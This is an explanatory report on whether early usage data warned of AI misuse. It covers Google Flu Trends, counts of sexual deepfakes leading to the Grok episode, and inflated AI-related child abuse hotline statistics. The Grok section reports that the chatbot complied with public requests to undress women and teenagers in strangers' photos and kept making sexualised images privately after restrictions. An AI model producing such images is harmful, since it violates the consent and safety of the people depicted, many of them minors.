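# Early usage data as a warning of AI misuse and harm

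## What usage data can and cannot warn of

Usage data are records of what people do with an AI system, including their conversations and requests, how often they download it and how long they use it. AI companies hold most of these records, and hotlines, web-measurement firms, survey researchers and academics hold the rest. A new tool usually spreads from a small group of first users, so their records might show a harmful use while it is still rare. Chatbots and image generators reached the general public in 2022, and people have since used them to make fake sexual images, write school essays, find companionship, run scams and break into computers. That is enough history to check whether early records showed harmful uses before they became common.

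### Who holds the evidence

The most detailed records are provider logs, which contain stored conversations and telemetry, the data a product collects automatically (timestamps, model versions, refusals). Who has them depends on how a model reaches its users. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes the company that develops a model, the host that runs it on servers, and the company that builds the application people use. OpenAI does all three for ChatGPT. When the language-learning company Duolingo builds a tutor on OpenAI's GPT-4, both Duolingo and the host handle the usage data, but customers expect the host not to look at it. A person who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may copy, and runs it on a private computer leaves no log with any company. This unlogged use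 is unlikely to be a random sample of all use, because people who want something a company forbids have a reason to run a model privately.

Even a complete log can leave a user's intent unclear. In *Grounding AI Policy*, Nicholas (2024) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot for an email requesting an unpaid payment. The user may be running a phishing scam or may simply be owed money. Nicholas's larger complaint was that AI companies gave outsiders no information about how people used their products. Companies now disclose somewhat more. Anthropic uses a privacy-preserving tool called Clio to compile statistics from conversations with its Claude models, and publishes the results. Several developers also issue threat reports, which describe the users they have banned for misuse and what those users were doing. These reports can describe a method in detail, but they cover only the accounts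 that the company caught and chose to write about.

Evidence from outside the companies is thinner but easier to get. Companies report suspected child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, a US hotline, but the number of reports depends on how hard companies look as well as on how much material there is. Web-traffic firms such as Similarweb estimate visits to a site, and app stores and model-sharing sites show downloads, but these figures measure interest in a tool, not what people did with it. Surveys can reach users of any tool, including open-weight models, but they take months and rely on people to admit what they did. Some researchers read the forums where enthusiasts swap methods, or ask users to donate their chat histories. Nicholas warns that people with the interest and skill to donate may not resemble users in general, and the same may be true of people who post on forums.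 Incident databases collect reports of harm, so their data mostly comes too late to serve as a warning.

### Leading indicators and lead time

A leading indicator is a measure that changes before the outcome does, as building permits change before construction does. For a harm, lead time is the time between a public warning signal and the point when an independent measure shows that the harm is widespread. The signal has to be public because schools, banks and legislatures can't act on one that stays inside a company's logs, though it may help the company. The measure has to be independent because if the same records are used to measure both the warning signal and the harm, growth in users or in detection effort will raise both, and the warning will seem to have come true whether or not the harm spread.

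Hindsight is a further trap. After almost any harm, somebody can find an old forum post that described it. Nobody counts the posts that described harms which never arrived. Five questions, asked of every case in the same way, give some protection:

1. What signal was public, and when? A date of publication counts, and the date on which a company privately noticed something does not.
2. What harm followed, by a measure from some other source?
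3. How long was the gap? It can be zero or negative, if the first good usage data appeared once the harm was already common.
4. Was the signal specific enough to act on? A rise in visits to image generators gives a head teacher nothing to do. A report that pupils are using a particular app on photographs of classmates does.
5. Did anyone act? This one complicates the others, because a warning that people heed in time may prevent the harm and so look, in the record, like a false alarm.

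### Early adopters

The sociologist Everett Rogers, whose theory of diffusion describes how new ideas and technologies spread, grouped people by how soon they adopt them. JoVE's teaching page *Diffusion of Innovation* lists the groups as innovators (2.5% of the population), early adopters (13.5%), the early majority (34%), the late majority (34%) and laggards (16%). The cutoffs are those of a bell curve, at one and two standard deviations from the average time of adoption. Here, as in ordinary speech, "early adopter" means anyone who takes up a technology well before most people do, including Rogers's innovators. In his scheme, innovators are risk-takers, which is a reason to doubt that the rest of the population will behave as they did.

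Recent figures for Claude show how a chatbot's early users can differ from later ones. Anthropic (2026) compared samples of conversations from November 2025 and February 2026. In the consumer product, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of conversations to 19%, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%, as new sign-ups brought in more casual users. People who had joined a year earlier devoted 38% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 44% for the newest arrivals. Long-standing users were over-represented in tasks like AI research and startup fundraising, and newcomers in tasks like writing haikus and checking sports scores. Anthropic notes that survivorship may explain some of this, because people who signed up a year ago and then gave up are not in the data. Still, a 2023 forecast of how the public would use chatbots, based on Claude's first users, would have overestimated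 the share of programming.

A changing user base can also make percentages misleading. Suppose 1% of a tool's first million users misuse it, which is 10,000 people. If the tool grows to 100 million users and the share falls to 0.02%, the rate of misuse has dropped fiftyfold, but the number of people misusing the tool has doubled to 20,000. Percentages can also shift with the time of year. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude conversations over the same three months, and Anthropic attributes part of the drop to winter holidays in some countries. Anyone monitoring student cheating without accounting for term dates could have mistaken that drop for a decline in cheating.

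The case for watching early users anyway comes from research on product design. In *Predicting the Source of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) argued that ordinary customers are poor judges of products they have never used, because experience ties them to familiar uses. In one experiment he cites, people who had just seen a paper clip holding papers were less likely to think of bending it into a hook. He proposed studying "lead users", who have needs that will become general in a market months or years before most of the market does, and who stand to gain a lot from a solution. Lead users are also tied to what they know, but they already know conditions that others will meet later, so he called them a "need-forecasting laboratory".

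Von Hippel and his colleague Glen Urban tried the method on software for designing circuit boards. They first asked experts where the field was heading and chose the trend toward packing components more densely. From 136 responses to a screening questionnaire, they then identified a group of users who already worked at high density and were often unhappy with the software on sale. In this group, 87% used surface-mounted components, a newer and more compact technique, compared with 56% of the others. According to *Lead User Analyses for the Development of New Industrial Products*, these users had unique and useful data about new needs and ways to meet them.

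The theory carries over to misuse fairly well. A fraudster or a person determined to make sexual images of a neighbour has a strong need, gains a lot from meeting it, and will put up with clumsy early software that most people would abandon. Extreme uses should therefore show up early. But the researchers had to choose the trend before they could say who was ahead on it, and the first half of the definition, needs that *will* be general, can only be confirmed afterwards. Some early users have odd habits that nobody else takes up. Early users can therefore show what a tool makes possible and what some people badly want from it, but they are poor evidence of how many others will come to want it.

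### The arithmetic of rare misuse

Even when a company knows which harmful use to look for, most serious misuse is hard to count because it has a low base rate, meaning that it is rare in the whole population being monitored.

Suppose a tool has 100 million users, of whom 10,000 misuse it. The company runs a decent classifier (a program that sorts conversations into categories) that catches 90% of the misusers and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. It will flag 9,000 misusers and 999,900 of the other 99,990,000 users. Its precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful, is therefore 9,000 out of 1,008,900, or about 0.9%.

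Nobody should ban a million people on that basis, but an early warning does not need to identify individuals. It needs a trend. Unfortunately the trend suffers from the same problem. With $N$ users, a share $p$ who misuse the tool, a catch rate $s$ and a false positive rate $f$, the number of flags is

$$F = N\,[\,p\,s + (1-p)\,f\,]$$

and when $p$ is tiny almost all of $F$ comes from the second term. If misuse doubles to 20,000 people, flags rise to 1,017,800, an increase of about 0.9%. If misuse stays where it was and the false positive rate drifts from 1.0% to 1.1%, flags rise to 1,108,890, or about 10%. A new slang term or a wave of novelists trying out crime plots could cause a drift of that size. On the chart, the harmless change looks eleven times as big as the doubling of misuse.

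A count of flags alone is close to worthless as a warning of anything rare, but reviewing a sample of the flagged cases can solve this. If trained reviewers read a random 10,000 of them, they should confirm about 89 before the doubling and about 177 after it, a difference well beyond chance. Multiplying the confirmed share by the total number of flags also cancels the drift, because extra false positives lower the share by the same factor as they raise the total. This method requires people to read users' conversations and to be able to tell the scammer from the unpaid creditor.

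### Google Flu Trends

The earlier attempt to read a harm off usage data that researchers have examined most closely is probably Google Flu Trends. Google launched it in November 2008. Its engineers took weekly counts of the 50 million most common search queries in the United States and compared each one with official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which collect from clinics the percentage of visits for influenza-like illness: a fever with a cough or sore throat. They kept the 45 queries that matched best and fitted a simple line,

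$$\text{logit}\,I(t) = \alpha\,\text{logit}\,Q(t) + \varepsilon$$

where $I(t)$ is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness in week $t$, $Q(t)$ is the share of searches that use the chosen queries, $\varepsilon$ is the error, and the logit of a share $x$ is $\ln(x/(1-x))$. The attraction was speed. CDC figures came out one to two weeks late and Google's about a day late. That is a lead over the official report and not over the disease, since the searches it looked for were those of people who were already ill.

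The Google Flu Trends model fit the data from the years used to build it very well, but it fit less closely in live use. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) reported in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* that its national R², where 1 is a perfect fit, fell from 0.91 to 0.64. For the Mid-Atlantic states, R² fell from 0.79 to 0.27.

Flu Trends missed almost all of the first wave of the H1N1 flu pandemic in spring 2009. Olson and colleagues estimated that it registered about 3% of the excess illness in the official data. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, found that the correlation with official figures dropped from 0.91 before the pandemic to 0.29 in that wave, even with the two weeks of heaviest news coverage left out. The study attributed the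 miss partly to the choice of queries. Nearly half of the model's search volume concerned complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and in 2009 people searched for these less than past seasons would have predicted. The model had also been trained only on seasonal outbreaks, and this one began in spring.

Google rebuilt the model that September with about 160 queries, more of them about flu itself. The new version matched the first wave with a correlation of 0.95, but this was a weak test because the first wave was now in its training data. In the winter of 2012–13, Flu Trends put the peak at 10.6% of doctor visits, while the CDC's figure was 6.1%. Its estimates also crossed the epidemic threshold eight weeks too soon and peaked three weeks late. They still rose and fell largely in line with the CDC's, with a week-to-week R² of 0.90 for the season, so anyone who checked only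 the correlation would have thought the system was working.

Olson and colleagues suggest that Google Flu Trends overshot because people changed how they searched, and because the epidemics it was trained on differed from later ones in season, region and age. Healthy people who look up flu because it is in the news are false positives, and a change in their number obscures the signal, as in the classifier example. Google was also adding suggested searches and possible diagnoses to its search engine, which can change what people type without anyone falling ill. The deeper fault was that nothing corrected the estimates during the season. Stefansen (2014) explained in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* that Google had retrained the model once a year and had used no CDC data during the season, which the new model would do. A year later, in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015), Google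 gave up its public site and turned to supplying data to research institutions.

Search data did help to estimate flu rates, although the usual conclusion is that they were useless. In *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, adding Flu Trends to estimates based on past official figures, and constantly readjusting the weighting, cut the average error by between 16% and 52.7%, depending on how much history the model used. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, corrected each week's Google estimate with official and Google figures from the preceding weeks. This reduced mean squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were also more accurate than the CDC's own first figures, which are provisional because some clinics report late. Two Google researchers, Mulc and Steele (2024), in *Compressing Search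 with Language Models*, replaced the short list of best-matching queries with millions of different ones. Their method uses a language model to turn each search phrase, even a misspelled one, into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then adds up these lists, weighted by how often people typed each phrase. Using search data alone, it estimated US flu rates at least as well as existing methods that also use past flu figures.

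All of these methods used the CDC's numbers to learn what a given pattern of searches meant. Those numbers are only a proxy for influenza. Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues (2011) point out in *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* that flu-like illness does not necessarily track infection with the influenza virus. But the numbers come from clinics and appear every week of the flu season, so an engineer can find out within two weeks that a model has drifted. No agency publishes a weekly count of people cheated by a cloned voice or drawn into a delusion by a chatbot.

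## Sexual deepfakes, from the 2019 counts to Grok

Sexual deepfakes have no official weekly count either, but the websites that host them display the videos openly, so outsiders can count them. A deepfake is a video, image or recording in which AI makes a real person appear to do or say something they never did. The word comes from a Reddit user who opened a forum in November 2017 for swapping the faces of famous women into pornographic films. Reddit removed the forum on 7 February 2018, and websites devoted to such videos began to appear that month.

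### The 2019 count

Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection, published a broad count of deepfake videos in September 2019. For *The State of Deepfakes*, Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) spent June and July searching Google for deepfake pornography sites, following links from forums, and using software to list the videos on the largest sites. They also searched ten popular mainstream pornography sites for the word "deepfake". The same search on YouTube brought up many videos *about* deepfakes, so there they counted the videos from channels that specialised in making them.

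Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos, up 84% from 7,964 in December 2018, about seven months earlier. About 96% were pornographic, and four of the sites dedicated to deepfake pornography had 134 million views in total. These numbers are rough. The report's appendix describes only the 2019 search, so part of the growth may come from a more thorough search, and Deeptrace had a product to sell. The high share of pornography is more reliable. Even if the researchers had missed nine non-pornographic videos for every one they found, pornography would still have made up more than two thirds of the total.

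Everyone in the pornographic videos the researchers analysed was a woman, and 99% worked in entertainment. The 99% figure is partly a result of the method, because the researchers looked up names from the video titles in Wikidata, a public database that covers well-known people. A neighbour or a classmate would not have shown up, so the count gave little warning of the risk to schoolgirls, though it was a good warning for actresses and singers.

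An app called DeepNude, which Ajder and colleagues treated as a case study, gave a better clue to what would happen to ordinary women. It went on sale on 23 June 2019 and turned one photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude in 30 seconds. Four days after the launch, the online magazine Motherboard published a critical article, and the rush of visitors knocked DeepNude's website offline. According to its creators, the app had 95,464 active users that month. They withdrew it, saying the world was not ready, and in July sold the business to an anonymous buyer for $30,000. By then other people were repackaging the software, and two new websites offered a supposedly improved version from $1 a photo.

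The usage data were a much better guide than the headlines to what people were making. Ajder and colleagues observed that much of the press coverage at the time was about threats to democracy and cyberattacks. Their own report gave three pages to pornography and six to politics and cybersecurity. Its two main political cases, from Gabon and Malaysia, were videos that people only suspected of being fake, and experts found no sign of manipulation in either. In a third case, someone made the American politician Nancy Pelosi appear to slur her words just by slowing down a clip.

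### Traffic, downloads and advertisements

By 2023 free image generators had made the DeepNude business easy to copy. In *A Revealing Picture*, a study for the network-analysis company Graphika, Lakatos (2023) identified 34 providers of "undressing" images. The web-traffic firm Similarweb estimated that their sites had over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023, and 52 Telegram groups offering such services had at least a million users. Lakatos also found that the number of Reddit and X posts and comments linking to these services rose from 1,280 in all of 2022 to more than 32,100 in the first nine months of 2023.

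These figures don't measure the number of images. One person may also visit several of the sites, and a rise in link spam reflects sellers' effort at least as much as buyers' interest. But the research was a far more usable warning than the 2019 count because it described a trade with suppliers, who relied on services that other companies could withdraw. The suppliers advertised on social media, took payment through companies such as PayPal and Stripe, and let customers sign in with their existing social media accounts. Lakatos judged that harassment, sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) and child abuse material would very likely follow.

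Graphika published its report in December 2023, too late to warn schools. Indicator, an online publication that tracks these services, reports that during that year girls in at least nine countries found out that male classmates had turned their photographs into nudes.

Some users preferred to make images on their own computers, where no provider could log them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, examined this use indirectly, by looking at the files people download first. A LoRA is a small add-on that teaches an existing image generator something new, such as one person's face. Making one can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer. The study collected the public records of every add-on or model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image generators. It found 34,439, which were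 downloaded 14,908,183 times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. In a separate set of 2,083 deepfake models labelled by hand, 96% depicted women.

One downloaded model can produce thousands of images or none, and not all the models were meant for pornography. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags. The records are more useful for tracking timing. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when a new open model called Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. The records also show a shift toward less famous targets, including one "celebrity" with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Anyone could have followed these figures month by month from late 2022, but the study appeared in May 2025.

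The last count before Grok showed surprisingly little overall growth. Indicator found that ten leading "nudifier" sites drew just over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier, though one of them, Clothoff, had more than doubled its traffic to 1.98 million visits. The ten-site total can't be compared with Graphika's 24 million, which covered more sites and counted visitors instead of visits. Meta had run more than 25,000 advertisements for such tools during the year. A forecaster extrapolating from these figures would have predicted a large, stable trade in 2026.

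### Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which at the time also owned the social network X. Grok has a public account on X, so a user could reply to a stranger's photograph with a request and Grok would publicly post the altered picture. On 29 December 2025, X introduced a one-click feature for editing images. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 311,762 Grok images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, a fourteenfold rise.

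The most quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, which published *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). It took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January, and used AI to help sort them. According to the table that The Decoder reproduced, 12,995 were sexualised. The share and its 95% margin of sampling error are

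$$\hat p=\frac{12{,}995}{20{,}000}\approx 65.0\%,\qquad 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{20{,}000}}\approx 0.7\text{ percentage points}$$

Applying this proportion to roughly 4.62 million images gives 3.0 million sexualised images, plus or minus about 31,000. The estimate for children rests on far fewer cases, because CCDH identified only 101 sexualised images of apparent children. Each image in the sample represents about 231 on X, which gives an estimate of 23,338. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

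Sorting errors could distort the share more than sampling error. If the sorting had wrongly counted one in twenty harmless images as sexualised, the share would rise by about 1.8 points, more than twice the sampling margin. The definition of "sexualised" matters even more. CCDH counted a picture as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual, so Musk's bikini picture counts.

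The method also could not establish consent. As Engadget noted, CCDH did not examine the prompts, so it could not distinguish an undressed photograph of a real woman from a picture of an invented one, or from a picture that a woman had requested of herself. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), nonetheless described all 3 million images as non-consensual.

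Indirect evidence suggests that a great many were. For *Grok Unleashed*, a study for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person summoning Grok had not written the original post. Roughly a quarter or more of the posts asked for an image, so these percentages do not translate directly into a rate of abuse. But in some of the requests he read, a teenager had posted a picture of herself with an innocent prompt, men underneath had asked Grok to undress or degrade her, and Grok had complied.

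The *New York Times* arrived at a lower total because it was counting something narrower.

| Estimate | Period | Images examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 Dec – 8 Jan | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 Dec – 8 Jan | 525,000, from 1–7 Jan | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Bouchaud | 25 Dec – 1 Jan | 20,000 | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |

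The newspaper used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. Forty-one per cent of 4.4 million images is 1.8 million. The shorter period explains little of the gap, since the two totals differ by only about 0.2 million images. Most of the gap comes from leaving out men and choosing a cautious figure. The three sources give similar percentages for women alone. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire were women, equivalent to 43% of all images. CCDH's figure for women was almost two million, according to a news story carried by Newswav, or a little over 40%.

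The figures for children agree less well. Bouchaud found 30 images of young girls or women in minimal attire, 0.15% of his sample, compared with CCDH's 0.5%. The two studies covered different periods, the AI Forensics sample was not random, and age is hard to judge from a face. Musk denied knowing of "any naked underage images", as Robins-Early (2026) reported in *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos*. CCDH's category does not require nudity, so its estimate does not contradict him.

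Counts made during the episode gave almost no advance warning. Indicator reported that the detection company Copyleaks was finding about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December in the part of the stream it watched. X first restricted image generation on 8 January, when it limited the feature to paying users, but most of the 4.4 million images had already appeared.

### Responses and the gap from 2019

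The Grok surge came six years and three months after the September 2019 count, but that interval overstates the lead time because surveys had found the harm earlier. Hawkins and colleagues, writing in May 2025, cite surveys in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and 13% of British teenagers had experienced such an image. That makes the gap at most about five and a half years, and measuring to the school cases of 2023 would shorten it to four. Hearing about an image is weak evidence of how many exist, but it comes from pupils rather than traffic logs.

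Deepfakes have also harmed politicians, more through pornography than through political deception. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women members. They used "linked" loosely, and only eight of the 50 had manipulated sexual images online at the time. Others appeared on pages that placed a politician's portrait next to a link to a nudifier, or only in leftover search results.

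Governments acted in those years, mostly against sharing the images. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without consent, including AI-made ones, and gave platforms a year to set up a process for removing them within 48 hours of a valid request. British rules now set the same deadline, according to Shultz and colleagues, while the EU sets none. MrDeepfakes, a forum that hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, also shut down in 2025. These measures apply after an image exists, and a victim usually has to find it first.

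The response to Grok was faster. Indonesia temporarily blocked it on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did the same the next day. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). On 14 January X stopped Grok's public account from making images that put real people in revealing clothing, but Conger and colleagues found that Grok's standalone app and website still made sexual images in private. Digital Watch explained that British law did not let Ofcom investigate the standalone service.

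Results have been slower. Ofcom, which can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, had made no finding against X when it narrowed its case to illegal content in October 2026. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters finding that Grok had continued to make sexualised images even when users said the subject had not consented. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the European Commission's investigation was still undecided in early December, and that Oregon and Virginia had sued SpaceX, xAI's new owner, only in late November. The company stressed the protection of children in its response to the suits.

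The clearest legal change is an EU ban on AI systems that make such images, in force since 2 December 2026. It covers tools built for the purpose and, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), general systems sold without reasonable safeguards. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban, and that the Council and Parliament added one the following spring. Counts of sexual deepfakes had been available for six years when the Commission made its proposal, but the ban was added only after the Grok episode.

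### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

It is easy to argue from this record that people ignored a clear warning. Researchers published the demand, the targets and the names of the service providers, and the trade kept growing. The counterargument is that the researchers were all describing small specialist sites, and that nobody could have predicted a one-click tool inside a major social network. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, lent this some support when he told the *Times* that earlier nudifying tools had never had Grok's distribution or ease of use. In Graphika's account, sellers advertised on the big platforms and the images were made elsewhere. Traffic was flat in October 2025, with no sign of a coming fourteenfold jump.

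The reply is right about scale and timing, but the dates contradict half of it. One-click undressing was on sale in June 2019 and drew nearly 100,000 users in its first month. Building it into a major platform was new, although xAI had already added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content to Grok in August 2025, according to TechSpot. That gave outsiders about four months to investigate, but they had trouble doing so. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research into such images by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch.

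The company was deciding whether to launch its own product, so it did not have to foresee anyone else's. The demand was already documented, and the law required the company to consider the risks. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, examined the three annual risk reports that X had filed under EU law and found that none assessed Grok and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item".

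A remedy was also known before the surge. Hawkins and colleagues had pointed out in May 2025 that filters on company-run image generators often make such pictures harder to produce. X tightened its own filters within about two weeks of the surge, and Grok's public account then largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis. X could apparently have done this in December, since the change doesn't seem to have depended on anything it learned in those two weeks.

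## The surge in AI-related child abuse reports

The estimate for children on Grok rested on a small sample, but the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), received 21.3 million reports in 2025. Almost all came from companies, because US law requires them to report suspected child sexual abuse material once they know of it. The reports look like a good foundation for an early warning, because one organisation collects them all and companies have been able to mark on the form since October 2023 that a file involves AI.

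### The official series

NCMEC counted about 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, according to a Bloomberg investigation that The Star carried as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*. The first half of 2025 brought 485,000. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) put the total for all of 2025 at more than 1.5 million, over 300 times the 2023 figure.

The *New York Times* made the half-year number public in July 2025, under the headline "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". A couple of months later, NCMEC wrote of an "alarming increase". The press release for a Senate bill on AI and abuse material then cited the newspaper as evidence that AI-generated material had proliferated. Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn traced this history in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (2026), where CSAM stands for child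 sexual abuse material.

Pfefferkorn had reason to doubt the headline. For a study published in May 2025, she and her colleagues had learned from interviews with people at AI companies, other platforms and NCMEC that the form's single "Generative AI" box was ambiguous. According to NCMEC's technical documentation, companies should tick it only for files they believe AI made. In practice, they also tick it when a user asks a chatbot for written abuse material, when a user uploads an old abuse photograph as part of a prompt, or when real photographs turn up in data gathered to train a model.

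She also noticed that 380,000 of the 485,000 reports came from Amazon, with OpenAI second at 75,000. Amazon's AI division had averaged 84 reports a day in 2024 and was now sending more than 2,000 a day. Pfefferkorn pointed out in a conference talk that summer that Amazon was an outlier, but the explanation came only when Bloomberg published its investigation on 29 January 2026.

### Amazon's scans

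None of Amazon's reports concerned AI-made images. Before training its models, the company had scanned billions of items from the public web for known abuse images of real children. Scanning software computes a short code for each file, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes in a database. Some methods give similar hashes to similar pictures, so they can recognise cropped or compressed copies. The company has to decide how close two hashes must be to count as a match, and Amazon told Bloomberg that it had deliberately chosen an over-inclusive threshold.

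The scans led to 1,098,047 CyberTipline reports in 2025, by Amazon's own account. After human review, the company confirmed 4,376 of them and retracted the other 1,093,671 as false positives. The precision was therefore

$$\frac{4{,}376}{1{,}098{,}047}\approx 0.40\%$$

which is less than half that of the imaginary classifier in the base-rate example. The scanner's error rate was nevertheless low. If "billions" means at least two billion, it wrongly flagged at most about one harmless item in 1,800, but known abuse images were far rarer than that.

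A loose threshold makes sense for cleaning training data, where losing a harmless picture hardly matters, but much less sense for a hotline, whose staff have to deal with every report. Amazon used the same matches for both purposes and reviewed them afterwards. NCMEC could not catch the errors because the reports contained neither the picture nor its hash. It told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false positives only the week before. NCMEC later told Senator Chuck Grassley that police could act on none of the AI division's 2025 reports, according to The Washington Times (2026).

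Pfefferkorn blamed both organisations. NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of building a more detailed reporting system, but that companies would still choose how much detail to provide. That is a fair explanation for the missing details but a weaker defence of the publicity, since NCMEC had known for at least a year that companies used the box in different ways and could have said so when it released the half-year total.

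### The other 400,000 reports

About 400,000 of the 2025 reports did not come from Amazon's AI division. In NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 182,000 of these involved people possessing AI-made abuse material, generating it or trying to. The figure matches the sum of three smaller ones that NCMEC had published in March 2026:

- 7,000 reports of users generating or possessing such material
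- 30,000 of users trying to generate it with uploaded images and written prompts
- 145,000 of users altering existing abuse files with AI tools, without a prompt

Four fifths of the 182,000 therefore fall into the last category, which is the vaguest. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) describes it as using AI to "engage with or alter" abuse files, which might include simply uploading one to an AI service. A further 12,000 reports concerned abuse material in training data, and 3,000 other uses such as grooming by chat. NCMEC could not tell what part AI had played in the rest. It put the number of these reports at 133,000 in March, but its page on AI now gives a figure of more than 200,000.

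Companies other than Amazon sent about 105,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, more than the whole industry had sent in 2024. That is not a small volume, although some of the rise may reflect companies reporting more readily, and few of the reports clearly involve a finished AI-made image. It counts against Pfefferkorn's first reaction in January, when she concluded that there had never been a massive increase in AI-made material and that reports of it were very low-volume. She was relying on a remark by Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon had come in "really, really small volumes".

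The box covered a million reports with no AI-made image in them, but it also missed most of the AI-made images that NCMEC found. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-made, while the companies that submitted files marked just over 11,000. NCMEC also identified more than 275 victims of AI-made material in that period. These labels and identifications are better evidence of harm than the reports are, but NCMEC gives them as running totals, which don't show how fast the numbers grew.

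People still cite the old series. In November 2026 Childlight, a child-safety research institute, calculated that AI-related reports had risen by more than 8,400% between 2023 and 2025, from 4,700 to over 400,000. The 2025 figure seems to exclude Amazon, which is an improvement. The 2023 figure is a poor baseline because companies had a box for marking reports as AI-related for only about three months of that year. Childlight warned that reporting practices could create the appearance of a surge, but IBTimes UK still ran the story as *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026).

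### The Internet Watch Foundation's counts

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse material online and gets it removed, counts more slowly because its analysts assess each image and video themselves, deciding whether it is illegal and whether AI made it. They first saw AI-made abuse images in spring 2023 and then studied one dark-web forum, where users had posted 20,254 AI images in a month, according to the World Childhood Foundation. The analysts assessed 11,108 of these and judged 2,978 to be illegal, including 2,562 that were realistic enough for British law to treat them like photographs (Munoz Aroca, 2023, *Global collaboration needed as thousands of AI-generated child sexual abuse images emerge*).

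When the IWF published these results on 25 October 2023, it warned in *‘Worst nightmares’ come true* (2023) that such images could "overwhelm" the internet. Its ordinary work that year, not counting the forum study, found only 51 web addresses with illegal AI-made images, according to IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*. The contrast shows how much the numbers depend on where analysts look.

Later figures come from several IWF publications. *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives the report counts for 2024 and 2025, and *Harm without limits* (2026) gives the video counts. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the half-year image count for 2026.

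| Period | Reports with realistic AI-made material | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 42 | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
| 2024 | 193 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 491 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| January–June 2026 | Not given | 6,310 | Not given |

The 2024 figure for images is calculated from the 2025 total of 8,029 images and videos, which was 14% higher than the year before according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The IWF first announced higher figures for 2024, 245 reports and 7,644 images, according to a Guardian story archived by News Sniffer. The most likely reason for the difference is that the first count included illegal images that did not look like photographs.

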